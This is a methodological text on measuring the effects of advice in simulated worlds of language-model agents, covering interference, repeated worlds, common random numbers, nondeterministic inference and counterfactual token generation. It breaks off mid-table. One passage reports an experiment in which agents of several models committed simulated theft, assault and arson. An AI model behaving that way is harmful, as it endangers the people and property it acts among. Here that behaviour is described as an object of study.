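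The analyst has to choose the mapping based on knowledge of the simulation. If every possible assignment affected every agent differently, each condition would occur only once and there would be nothing to average. *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) makes the problem manageable by assuming that an agent's condition depends only on its neighbourhood in a fixed network. That assumption could work for friendships in AIvilization, but not for prices or education quotas, which link all agents to one another.

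Even a well-estimated exposure effect may not help the platform decide, a point made in the title of *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024). In the quota example, the first agent to receive the advice gains about 15 percentage points. The other 999 lose about 0.015 points each, which is far too little to detect by comparing agents with and without one instructed neighbour, but together their losses equal the instructed agent's gain.

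### Assigning different shares of advice

The most direct way to measure the overall effect is to create many separate worlds, give the advice to every agent in a randomly chosen half, and give a neutral message to every agent in the rest. In the quota example, the average share of eligible agents would be the same in both sets of worlds. This design does not measure the direct or spillover effects, because no world contains both instructed and uninstructed agents.

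To measure all the effects, experimenters can randomise twice, in what is called a saturation design. They assign each world a share of instructed agents, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then pick those agents at random within each world. Comparing instructed with uninstructed agents in the 50% worlds gives the direct effect, and comparing uninstructed agents in the 50% worlds with agents in the 0% worlds gives the spillover effect. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that with a single group this design reduces to an ordinary randomised trial, so a test within one world can be no more than that.

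*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* used such a design in Honduras. The researchers randomly assigned each village a share of households to receive a health programme, then randomly chose the households. They assumed partial interference, meaning that households could influence others in their own village but not those in other villages. Their main analysis estimated the total effect by comparing treated households with households in villages that had no programme.

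Villages are clusters, groups whose members have much more contact with each other than with outsiders. An experimenter could form clusters of AIvilization agents that often talk to one another and give every agent in a cluster the same message. This would keep most advice from leaking to uninstructed agents through conversation. But the clusters would still trade in the same market and compete in the same education ranking, so instructed clusters could take eligible places from the others, as individual agents did. To prevent this, each cluster would need its own market and quota, which would in effect make it a separate world.

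Two-stage trials are rare among people, partly because they require many separate communities. A simulation can create as many as the computing budget allows. *Spillover benefit of pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV prevention* ran a two-stage trial inside a simulation of sexual networks. It first randomised connected groups of agents, then the agents within each group, and assumed that an agent's outcome depended on its own treatment and on the share of its group that was treated. AIvilization's operators could open several servers and randomly assign new owners to them, though owners on different servers could still exchange tips outside the game.

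### Switching the advice on and off

If only one world is available, the experimenters can change the policy over time, giving every agent the study advice in some weeks and the neutral message in others. The program picks the weeks at random so that a holiday or a new version of the app does not always coincide with the same message. Because the whole population changes together, the comparison includes the effects of prices and conversation.

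The difficulty is carry-over, where one week's policy still affects the next. Suppose the advice adds 8 hours of study in the week an agent receives it and leaves a habit that adds 6 hours in the following week. If weeks with and without the advice alternate, they will differ by only 2 hours. Leaving out the first few days after each switch helps if the habit fades quickly, but if it lasts for weeks, leaving out all the affected days would leave little usable data.

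Jobs are an especially poor outcome to measure with this design. Agents keep their education points after the advice stops, so the threshold for chief executives also stays high. The twelve-week period in the proposed trial would contain several switches, and an agent's final job could not be attributed to any one week. Switching would better suit outcomes that respond within hours, such as whether an agent chooses to study or work next. Even then, the number of weeks would limit the evidence, even if agents made many thousands of choices each week.

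### Why 80 agents can count as 16

Agents in the same world share its history. A shortage of circuit boards, an unusual choice by the mayor or an idea that spreads through conversation can help or harm many of them at once. Another run with the same instructions would have different shortages and ideas. The within-world correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between worlds under the same policy, rather than between agents in one world.

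When an experiment assigns whole worlds to a policy, *n* agents in one world provide as much information about the policy's average outcome as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent agents. With 80 agents and a correlation of 0.05, this is 80 / 4.95, or about 16. With 1,000 agents it is still less than 20, and no number of agents can take it past 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

The trial proposed earlier needed about 1,250 independent agents per group to detect a rise in success from 25% to 30%. If the experimenters assigned policies to whole worlds instead of to individual agents, they would need about 78 worlds of 80 agents for each policy. With 1,000 agents in each world, they would still need 64 worlds. Adding worlds therefore helps far more than adding agents to the same worlds.

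An A/B test within one world suffers less from this problem, because a shortage or a price rise affects both groups and largely cancels out of the difference between them. It does not cancel when each policy has its own world. With one world per policy, the observed difference is

effect of the policy + luck of the first world − luck of the second.

Adding agents makes the estimate of this sum more precise but cannot separate its parts. We also cannot estimate from these data how large the luck usually is, because that requires at least two worlds with the same policy. One remedy is to re-run a saved world with and without the instruction. This can make the two histories more alike, but it must also be repeated.

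### The AIvilization planner experiment

In the planner experiment described earlier, with 80 agents per version, the full planner led the single-branch version by 14.51 education points in the high-technology task (95% interval 11.75 to 17.28). Fan and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the agents within each batch, so it reflects variation among agents in the same batch but not variation between batches.

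They do not state how many times they ran each version, and they name replication with different random seeds as a next step. If each version ran once in its own world and the within-world correlation was 0.05, the published standard deviations give the wider intervals in the last column below. The first two rows compare the full planner with the single-branch version. The third row comes from a task about wealth and education, and compares the full planner with a version that does not break objectives into smaller tasks.

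| Outcome | Difference | Published interval | Interval with a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, high-technology task | +14.51 | 11.75 to 17.28 | 8.1 to 20.9 |
| Net worth, high-technology task | +34,807 | 18,001 to 52,668 | −4,700 to 74,300 |
| Education, wealth and education task | −33.14 | −47.30 to −18.99 | −66.0 to −0.3 |

The first result is fairly robust, since its interval would include zero only if the correlation were about 0.25 or higher. The net-worth result is not robust, since even a correlation of 0.05 makes it compatible with no difference. Nobody has measured the correlation in these runs, so the last column shows only how much the conclusions depend on it. Three or four more batches per planner would provide much better evidence than more agents in the same batches.

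### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company Emergence AI compared language models by running whole worlds of agents. Each of the five worlds had ten agents with the same roles, rules and starting resources, and ran for up to 15 days. Four worlds used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents could vote on laws, trade and commit crimes such as theft, assault and arson, and they died if they ran out of energy. The company's own account, *Emergence World*, gives these crime counts.

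| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcome was the same each time, so at least some of the contrasts between models are probably real. But the figures come from one "representative" run per configuration, and the paper doesn't say how many runs there were or how much they varied. Suppose each model had three runs, and all three Claude worlds survived while all three Grok worlds died out. A split that perfect would still have a 10% chance of occurring if the model made no difference. With four worlds each, the chance would be about 3%.

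The 683 crimes in the Gemini world do not make up for the missing runs, because one agent's crime can provoke another and a few agents can commit most of them. In the mixed world, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown by agent, although the company reports a higher total of 352. Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. Angelo's (2026) report in Fortune, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, gives one outcome per model without that caution.

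Akkil and colleagues also suggest that agents adapt to the behaviour around them, which would be a form of interference. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the Grok-only world but 0.4% in the mixed world. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own world, but one committed three in the mixed world. However, the mixed world had only three Grok agents, filling three of the ten roles, and one of them committed nine of their ten crimes. The Grok-only world also lasted only about four days. To test whether mixing models caused these changes, the experimenters would need many mixed and unmixed worlds, with the same model in the same roles in both.

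### Experiments that repeat whole groups

GovSim shows why repetition matters. Piatti and colleagues ran each model with five random seeds in each of three scenarios. With GPT-4o, eight of the 15 groups kept their resource going for the full twelve months. Since eight is not a multiple of five, at least one scenario must have had both outcomes, although its agents had the same model and instructions. A single run of that scenario could have made GPT-4o look cooperative or reckless.

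They then tested an instruction based on "universalization", the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They told every agent in a group how much each could take before the resource would shrink. Averaged across models, groups with this message lasted four months longer and gained 29 more units of the resource. These averages exclude two combinations of model and scenario in which groups already lasted the full year without the message. Because whole groups received the message, the comparison estimates the effect of telling everyone, including any effect of one agent's restraint on the others. The models are now old, so the gain may be different for current ones.

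*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used many more repetitions. The study randomly assigned different forms of organisation to teams of one manager and eight programmers, with all the agents in a team running on the same model. It usually ran each combination of model and organisation about 30 times. In one form of organisation, the manager named a programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and was allowed to change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole team.

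One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. The other task was to recommend news articles, and the score was the share of recommendations that were not misinformation. The table shows the average change from an ordinary team, in percentage points.

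| Change to the team | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Both | +31.8 | +8.5 |

All of these gains were statistically significant except the safety lead's effect on news. Both analyses counted each team's finished program as one observation, with 1,054 runs for sepsis and 1,079 for news. Comparing the safety lead with the other programmers on the same team would have made no sense, because they all share one result and the lead's job is to change what the others produce.

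The sepsis scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points between runs. With one team of each kind, the standard error of the difference would therefore be about 38 points, larger than the safety lead's average benefit. Using 30 teams of each kind would reduce it to about 7 points. Repeating the runs also showed that the safety lead's effect differed widely between models. On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead raised the score by 79 points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview but made almost no difference for the company's older Opus 4.1.

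Srinivasan and colleagues also examined why the safety lead helped. Teams with a lead more often tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 76% of the lead's estimated benefit on the sepsis task. The researchers caution that this share is not a causal estimate, because they assigned the safety lead at random but only observed the behaviours.

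## Re-running the same world with and without the instruction

If each policy runs in a separate world, the worlds differ by chance as well as by policy. Experimenters can reduce the chance differences by giving both policies the same past. For example, they run a simulated world for a month, then pause it and make two complete copies. They write the study advice into an agent's long-term memory in one copy and the neutral message into the same agent's memory in the other. They then run both copies for another twelve weeks and compare the agent's job in the two copies.

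Experimenters can run two copies of the same twelve simulated weeks, one with the message and one without, which is impossible in a trial with people. Until the message arrives, the agent has the same personality, savings, friends and memories in both copies, so none of these can act as a confounder. The experimenters also choose whose memory to change. They can advise a single agent to measure the direct effect of one owner's advice, or every agent in the copy to measure the overall effect, including any rise in prices and education thresholds.

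They then repeat the pair of runs many times with new random numbers. They also start from several different saved worlds, since a shortage in one could make the advice look unusually good or bad.

### What to save

For a world like AIvilization, the save would have to include at least the following.

| Part of the world | What to save |
|---|---|
| Agents' circumstances | Energy, satiety, health, money, goods, housing, education, job |
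| Agents' minds | Short-term and long-term memory, portrait, goals, current plan and unfinished tasks |
| Shared institutions | The market's pools of goods and coins, job holders, pending applications, the mayor's records |
| Timing | The clock, actions under way, the order in which agents act |
| Chance | The seed and current state of every random number generator |
| Language model | Exact version, standing instructions, sampling settings, serving software and hardware |
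| Outside input | Owners' messages and the time of each |

A save can be incomplete without anyone noticing. If it omits the planner's top-level split of each goal, for example, every agent will make a new plan when the copy starts. This happens in both the instructed and uninstructed copies, so comparing them is still fair, but the result now applies to a world in which everyone has just re-planned. Comparing the instructed copy with the original log would be unfair, because only the copy was restarted. The experimenters should therefore re-run the uninstructed version too, even though they already have a record of it.

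### An average effect or one agent's effect

An owner may want to know whether the advice would raise an agent's chance of getting a good job. That chance is an average over many possible futures of the saved world. To estimate the advice's effect, the experimenters can run 500 copies of that world with the advice and 500 without, using any random numbers, and compare the success rates.

It is harder to say whether an agent that followed the advice and became a chef would have become one anyway. That question concerns a single history, so the second copy must have the same luck as the first and differ only because of the advice. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers: both copies use the same random draw for the same event, such as the mayor's decision on a particular application.

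### What shared luck saves

Common random numbers also make the average more precise. Let *a* be the distance of *Y*(1) from its mean in a given pair of runs, and *b* the distance of *Y*(0) from its own mean. The variance of the difference is the average of (*a* − *b*)², which expands to *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. Therefore

Var(*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)) = Var(*Y*(1)) + Var(*Y*(0)) − 2 Cov(*Y*(1), *Y*(0)).

Suppose an agent's education score after a month has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, with or without the advice, so each variance is 100. If the two runs in a pair use independent random draws, their covariance is zero and the difference between their scores has a variance of 200. If sharing the draws gives the scores a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 90, and the variance of the difference falls to 100 + 100 − 180 = 20. To estimate the average effect with a standard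 error of 1 point, the experimenters would need 200 pairs with independent draws but only 20 with shared draws.

The covariance affects only the precision of the estimate. The mean of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) equals the mean of *Y*(1) minus the mean of *Y*(0), however closely the runs are related. Experimenters who can't match the random numbers still get a valid estimate of the average effect if they do enough runs.

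### Why the same seed is not enough

A program usually takes its random numbers from a generator that turns a seed into a fixed sequence. Even so, using the same seed in both copies often fails to give them the same chance events. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why.

In their example, a program simulates who catches a disease on a given day. Without a vaccine, the first number in the sequence results in person 1 being infected, the second determines that person's incubation time, and the third determines whether person 2 falls ill. If person 1 has been vaccinated, the same first number may no longer result in an infection. The program then skips the incubation time and uses the second number to determine whether person 2 falls ill. Person 2 may therefore be ill in one run and healthy in the other, although person 1's vaccination has no effect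 on person 2's risk that day.

In AIvilization, an agent that stays out of work to study would not apply for a job. If the mayor's decision on that application would have used a random number, every later event that draws on the same sequence gets a different number. The two runs may soon be no more alike than runs with different seeds. Buffalo and colleagues note that the covariance can even be negative, in which case pairing makes the estimate worse. With a correlation of −0.2, the variance in the example above would be 240.

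Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and the name of the event:

*U* = *g*(seed, event).

The event might be "mayor's decision, agent 12, week 5". The function *g* always returns the same number for the same inputs, and different inputs give numbers that behave like independent draws. If agent 12 does not apply that week, the program never computes that number, and the other agents' numbers stay the same. A new seed changes all the numbers, so the next pair of runs uses a new set of draws. Buffalo and colleagues recommend two existing functions. One takes about twice as long as a standard generator and the other is about 5% faster, not counting the time needed to build the event names.

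The simulation framework Vivarium uses this approach. *Random Number Generation*, part of its manual, gives the example that if a truck hits a simulated person in one run, the same truck must hit that person at the same moment in the other, unless the experiment is about traffic accidents.

The modeller still has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient who sees one health worker in the first run and a different one in the second. The modeller can attach the random number to the patient's appointment, which keeps it the same, or to the pair of patient and worker, which changes it. Attaching it to the appointment assumes that the model already includes everything about the workers that affects the patient's risk. The same problem arises when an agent sells its goods to a different buyer after receiving advice.

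The event's name must also leave out anything the instruction could change. If it included the number of applicants for a job, one extra applicant would change the luck of all the others. Numbering agents in the order they join would cause a similar error if the instruction changed how many agents joined.

### The measured savings

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured how much proper matching saves in three disease models. They gave each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers, reset that sequence to a known position at every time step, and gave each simulated person a fixed place in it. They compared this with running the same models using a single central generator and the same seed in both versions, so the savings below are beyond any from reusing the seed.

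| Simulated programme | Outcome | Reduction in runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing severe bleeding after childbirth, 10% coverage | Mothers' deaths after ten years | 38-fold |
| The same, 90% coverage | Mothers' deaths after ten years | 3-fold |
| Vaccination in an epidemic, 5% coverage | Infections | More than 10-fold |
| The same, 90% coverage | Infections | About 20% |
| Male circumcision against HIV | Infections averted after 5 years | 24-fold |
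| The same | Infections averted after 20 years | 2.3-fold |
| The same | Infections averted after 50 years | 1.4-fold |

A programme that reaches few people leaves most events unchanged, so the two runs stay highly correlated. A large programme changes more events, and over several decades even a limited one affects most of the population. On this evidence, matching would help much more in measuring what one advised agent does in the first few days than in measuring who holds which job twelve weeks after every agent received the advice.

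Matching also removed some misleading results. In many pairs that shared only a seed, continuing the circumcision programme appeared to cause more HIV infections, but very few matched pairs showed this. Klein and colleagues point out that these few results can be genuine, because preventing one infection can change who meets whom and lead to others.

Matching is not guaranteed to help in every model. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* describes a technique that works well across many models but is provably beneficial only for a limited class of them. A small pilot can show whether matching helps in a given simulation by comparing the variance of matched and unmatched differences.

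### Why language models give varying answers

The agents' decisions also vary by chance, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler draws one. Experimenters who run the model themselves can control these draws, or set the "temperature" to zero so that the sampler always takes the most probable token.

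Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can slightly change the result, and occasionally this changes which token is the most probable. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

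Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics processor can repeat the same large multiplication 1,000 times with exactly the same result. But a server groups incoming requests into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the processor adds the numbers, which can change the result. Batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at that moment, so an answer can vary with how busy the server is.

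In a re-run, this can link agents that have no contact in the simulated world. An extra request from the advised agent may change how other agents' requests are batched, and so change their answers. The random number sequence in the disease example created a similar false link between persons 1 and 2.

The differences can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the most probable token always chosen. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on math competition problems varied by up to 9% in that study, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. For models that reason at length before answering, outputs diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every problem.

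*The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls the sampling, but controlling the rounding takes suitable serving software. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software whose results do not depend on the batch, but it makes the main calculations about 20% slower, and its results can still differ between types of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents a newer system, ReproFuse, that gives identical results on different types of processor as well. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that storing the numbers with higher precision largely removes the problem.

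None of this helps if the provider has withdrawn the version of the model the agents used. Experimenters can avoid that risk by using a downloadable model and keeping their own copy. They can also run both copies of the world on a newer model. That comparison is fair, but it measures the advice's effect on agents run by the newer model, which may differ from its effect on the original agents. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the same hint helped one version of Gemini and hurt a later one.

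### Reusing the luck behind each token

To keep the sampling luck fixed, experimenters need a sampler that separates the model's probabilities from the random numbers. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a method known as Gumbel-max. For each possible token, the sampler adds a random number *U* to the logarithm of the token's probability *p*, and picks the token with the highest total:

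chosen token = the one with the largest log *p* + *U*.

If the *U*s come from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. The re-run uses the same *U*s, but the probabilities can change.

Suppose an agent must choose between "study" and "work". The model gives "study" a probability of 40% without the advice and 70% with it. The agent picks the option with the higher total of log probability plus *U*. In one history, *U* is 0.2 for "study" and 0.5 for "work". Without the advice, the totals are −0.72 for "study" and −0.01 for "work", so the agent works. With the advice, they are −0.16 and −0.70, so it studies. If *U* for "work" had been 2.0, the agent would have worked in both cases.

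The next table shows how often each pair of choices would occur over many histories.

| Choice | Same luck in both runs | Separate luck |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in both | 40% | 28% |
| Studies only with the advice | 30% | 42% |
| Studies only without the advice | 0% | 12% |
| Works in both | 30% | 18% |

Both columns give an average effect of 30 percentage points. But when the two runs use separate random numbers, the advice appears to stop 12% of agents from studying. Those agents' behavior changed only because they drew different numbers.

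Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes far less memory than saving a *U* for each of the thousands of possible tokens. Restarting with the same seed would not work for a re-run that begins halfway through a reply, because the generator would return to the beginning of its sequence and give the remaining tokens the wrong numbers.

Researchers tested the method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. After the models answered 2,000 questions, the researchers changed one token in each answer, once in the first half and once in the second, and had the model rewrite everything after it. The new endings were closer to the originals when the model reused the random numbers from the original answer than when it drew new ones.

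Even when the random numbers are held fixed, changing a detail that seems irrelevant can change how a model's story ends. In one test, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island but loses everything. When the researchers renamed her Maeve and kept the same random numbers, the story began the same way, but this captain wished for her lost love and got him back.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for texts generated without saving the random numbers. Many sets of *U*s could have produced a given text, so the method draws one at random from those that fit and uses it to generate the alternative. This requires the model's probabilities but not the original random number generator. An experimenter with old logs and the original model could use the same approach to start a matched re-run.

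Sharing the random numbers can also reduce the number of runs needed with language models, as it does in disease simulations. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that comparing models on standard tests can take fewer samples this way.

### An agent that acts on its surroundings

An agent's choices also affect its environment, which is itself partly random. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) extends the method to this case. An agent receives a request from the operator of a mobile phone network, configures the network, observes its performance and writes a report. The goal is to determine what the report would have been if the operator had asked for something else.

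They reused the random numbers that had been used to sample the agent's tokens. They also trained a neural model to estimate which random network conditions could explain the performance the agent had observed, then replayed those conditions in a simplified simulator with the agent's new settings.

The "real" network in their test was a detailed simulation of a single 5G cell, so the researchers could re-run it with the same random seed to get the correct answer. Across 100 test cases, the method's average error in data speed was about half that of a fresh run on the detailed network. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the method's report as the closest to the correct one in 92 cases. The fresh runs were at a disadvantage because their random draws differed from those in the history that the method was trying to reconstruct.

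In a fully simulated world, the experimenters could save the random numbers that drive the surroundings instead of estimating them. But the test covered only one agent, one request and one report. Farzaneh and colleagues leave to future work three features that AIvilization has: longer exchanges, groups of agents, and people who respond along the way.

### Is the matched history the true one?

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that reusing the random numbers is unnecessary for saying what a model might have written. If the model truly chooses at random, its original choice gives no information about what it would have chosen after a different prompt, so it is enough to run the model again on the new prompt. On this view, reusing the random numbers adds a preference for answers close to the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language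 Model Agents* (2025) similarly notes that conditioning on the original token always makes that token more likely in the alternative history.

Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the method involves a choice about what randomness to hold fixed. Two samplers can give every token the same probability and still give different answers about what would have happened in a particular history. In the study-or-work example, one choice implies that 30% of agents study only because of the advice, and another implies 42%. No number of runs could show which figure is correct.

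This dispute doesn't affect the average effect, which is 30 points under both approaches as long as the experimenters draw new random numbers for each pair. Anyone making a claim about one agent's history should state how the sampler works and which random numbers the two copies shared. Beckers also points out that the companies behind the most popular models don't give outsiders access to the sampler, so users of those models have to rely on fresh runs anyway.

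### Testing an unchanged copy

Before adding an instruction, the experimenters should restart an unchanged copy from the save and compare its log with the original, event by event. If the save is complete and the random draws are the same, the two logs will be identical. If they differ, the first difference helps locate the fault. For example, if an agent's plan changes at the restart, the save is probably missing part of the planner's state.

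A second test is to add a step that draws a random number and does nothing with it, such as a placebo vaccine in the disease model. Any change in the results means the extra draw has changed the random numbers used for other events. Buffalo and colleagues caution that passing this test does not prove every event is properly matched.

If the language model's server cannot reproduce its answers, the experimenters can store each prompt with its reply. Whenever an agent sends an identical prompt at the same point in the re-run, the program returns the stored reply. Agents that the advice has not yet affected will then behave as before. If a prompt differs by even one word, the model has to write a new reply.

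If exact reproduction is still impossible, running many unchanged copies shows how much the results vary without any advice. Suppose an agent's final wealth has a standard deviation of 300 coins across those copies. If the agent then ends 200 coins above their average in a single advised copy, that is little evidence that the advice worked.

Small differences between runs matter because they grow. A rounding error can change one token early in an agent's reasoning, and the new token can lead to a different decision. For example, the agent might buy a circuit board an hour earlier, which raises the price and leads another agent not to buy. If every affected agent affected two new ones each day, the number affected would triple daily and reach 59,049 after ten days, more than twice the 26,434 characters in the AIvilization portrait logs.

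Perfect matching would prevent rounding errors from starting such a chain, but the advice could still start one. Suppose a neighbour becomes rich in the advised copy because the advised agent was studying and missed a bargain. The advice caused the neighbour's fortune in that history, but one such case is no reason to expect the same result in another pair of runs. Experimenters therefore need many pairs even when they can match every random number.

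### Was the advice necessary, or sufficient?

The richest character in AIvilization had received guidance from its creator. Someone who asks whether the guidance was responsible for its wealth may want to know whether the character would have failed without it, while the owner of a failing agent wants to know whether advice would have made it succeed. In *From Plausible to Causal*, Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers testing policies in simulated online communities report a separate probability for each question.

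Let *X* be 1 if the suspected cause is present, and *Y* be 1 if the outcome occurs. The probability that the cause was necessary is

PN = P(*Y*(0) = 0 | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1).

This is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, in cases where both were present. The probability that the cause would have been sufficient is

PS = P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X* = 0, *Y* = 0),

the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome, in cases where both were absent.

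Their example is a bot that replies calmly to the first rude message in a discussion. The outcome is severe harassment, and the cause is the *absence* of the bot. It occurs in 30% of discussions without the bot and 8% with it. If the bot never makes a discussion worse, 1,000 discussions divide as follows.

| What happens | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Harassment with or without the bot | 80 |
| Harassment only without the bot | 220 |
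| No harassment in either case | 700 |

Of the 300 discussions that turn into harassment without the bot, 220 would have stayed civil with it, so PN is 220/300, or 0.73. Of the 920 that stay civil with the bot, 220 would have turned into harassment without it, so PS is 220/920, or 0.24. The bot's absence was therefore probably necessary for a given case of harassment, but most civil discussions would have stayed civil without the bot. With *p*₁ for the rate when the cause is present and *p*₀ for the rate when it is absent, the general formulas are

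PN = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ and PS = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀).

The formulas assume exogeneity and monotonicity. Exogeneity means there is no confounder, which experimenters ensure by choosing which copies contain the bot. Monotonicity means the cause never works in the opposite direction, so no discussion turns into harassment because the bot is there. The second assumption is less certain, since some people may find the bot patronising.

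If monotonicity fails, the formulas give the lowest possible values of PN and PS. Suppose the bot provokes harassment in 50 discussions that would otherwise have stayed civil. Then only 30 discussions turn into harassment both with and without the bot, and 270 do so only without it. The rates are still 30% and 8%, but PN is 0.90 and PS is 0.29.

The estimated PN also depends on which random numbers the re-run reuses. If every discussion had the same 30% and 8% risks and the re-run used entirely new random numbers, 92% of the discussions that turned into harassment would stay civil when re-run with the bot. Counting these cases would give a PN of 0.92 instead of 0.73.

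Suppose that 30% of agents get a job at the level of chef or above with the study advice and 25% do without it. The formulas give a PN of 0.17 and a PS of 0.07. At least one in six of the agents who succeeded with the advice would have failed without it, and at least one in fifteen of those who failed without it would have succeeded with it. These are minimum figures because the advice may prevent some agents from getting a job they would otherwise have got.

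Goyal and colleagues stress that the definition of success also matters. If success meant becoming a chief executive, and the advice raised the share of agents who did so from 1% to 2%, PN would be 0.50 and PS only 0.01. All these probabilities describe agents in the simulation, and applying them to people would require separate evidence.

### Owners who cannot react

On a public platform, even a complete save of the world can leave out the agents' owners. Suppose an agent took a job in the original history, and its owner wrote in chat, "Congratulations on becoming a chef!" In the re-run, the agent receives the study advice and is still unemployed that day. If the program replays the message, the agent may store a false fact about its career in long-term memory. Similarly, a recorded command to sell a circuit board may reach an agent that doesn't have one.

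Missing messages can matter more. If the advised agent runs out of food in the second week, a real owner might notice and tell it to take a job. The recorded owner had no reason to write that, because the original agent was earning a wage. Suppose 25% of agents succeed without the advice. With it, 30% succeed if their owners can step in, but only 20% if the program replays the old messages. The advice then helps in the live world and hurts in the re-run, and both results can be correct.

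The replay measures what the advice would do if every owner kept sending the same messages at the same times, whatever happened to the agent. A live trial also includes the owners' reactions. Deleting all later messages measures the effect on agents whose owners have left, so it does not recover those reactions either.

The problem also extends beyond the advised agent. If the advised agent's purchases raise the price of circuit boards, the owners of other agents might tell their agents to wait, sell, or make boards themselves. But those owners wrote their recorded messages in response to the old price.

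A re-run can still give a useful answer up to the first moment when an owner would have seen something different. If the advised agent's owner returns after two days, and the owners of any other affected agents stay away at least that long, the experimenters can measure how many hours the agent studies in those two days. They can't use the same method to measure how the agent is doing by the twelfth hiring round. They could have a language model play the owners for the remaining weeks, but they would first have to show that the model steps in when real owners would.

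## What a difference between two prompts measures

A language model that plays an owner stands in for a person. Many simulated populations consist entirely of models standing in for voters, shoppers or patients, and researchers build them to learn how a message would affect real people. Even perfect random assignment can mislead them about this. A model fills in whatever its prompt leaves unsaid about a person, and it does so from the whole prompt, including the message being tested, so changing the message can also change which person the model simulates.

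*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial of two health coaches. The prompt tells the model that it is a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model may answer as a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, so the model may answer as someone less active. This change in the simulated person's unstated traits, caused by the wording of the treatment, is called persona drift. If the second man is happier with his coach, the coach may be better, or the man may just be easier to please.

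### Two populations behind one description

Let *L* be the traits that the prompt states, such as age and sex, and *X* all of the person's traits, including the unstated ones. *A* is 1 for one message and 0 for the other, and *Y* is the outcome. People have their traits before they enter a trial, so random assignment gives both groups the same mix of people, on average. Among people who fit the description *L*, the average outcome under message *a* is

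E[*Y*(*a*) | *L*] = Σₓ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*, *L*] · P(*X* = *x* | *L*).

The first factor is the average response of people with traits *x*, and the second is how common such people are. A simulated person has no traits beyond *L* until the model starts to write, and by then the model has also read the message. The simulation's average is therefore

E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *L*] = Σₓ E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*, *L*] · P(*X* = *x* | *A* = *a*, *L*).

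The mix of people now depends on the message. Lin and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which people's traits influence what happens to them. Athletes are more likely than other people to talk to a technical coach, and a model that has learned this association will use it.

Suppose researchers use a model to simulate school leavers and predict how being advised to study would affect real ones. Including the advice in the prompt makes the model more likely to portray someone ambitious.

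| | Ambitious people | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good job without the advice | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a good job with the advice | 55% | 25% |
| Share of the simulated people without the advice | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the simulated people with the advice | 70% | 30% |

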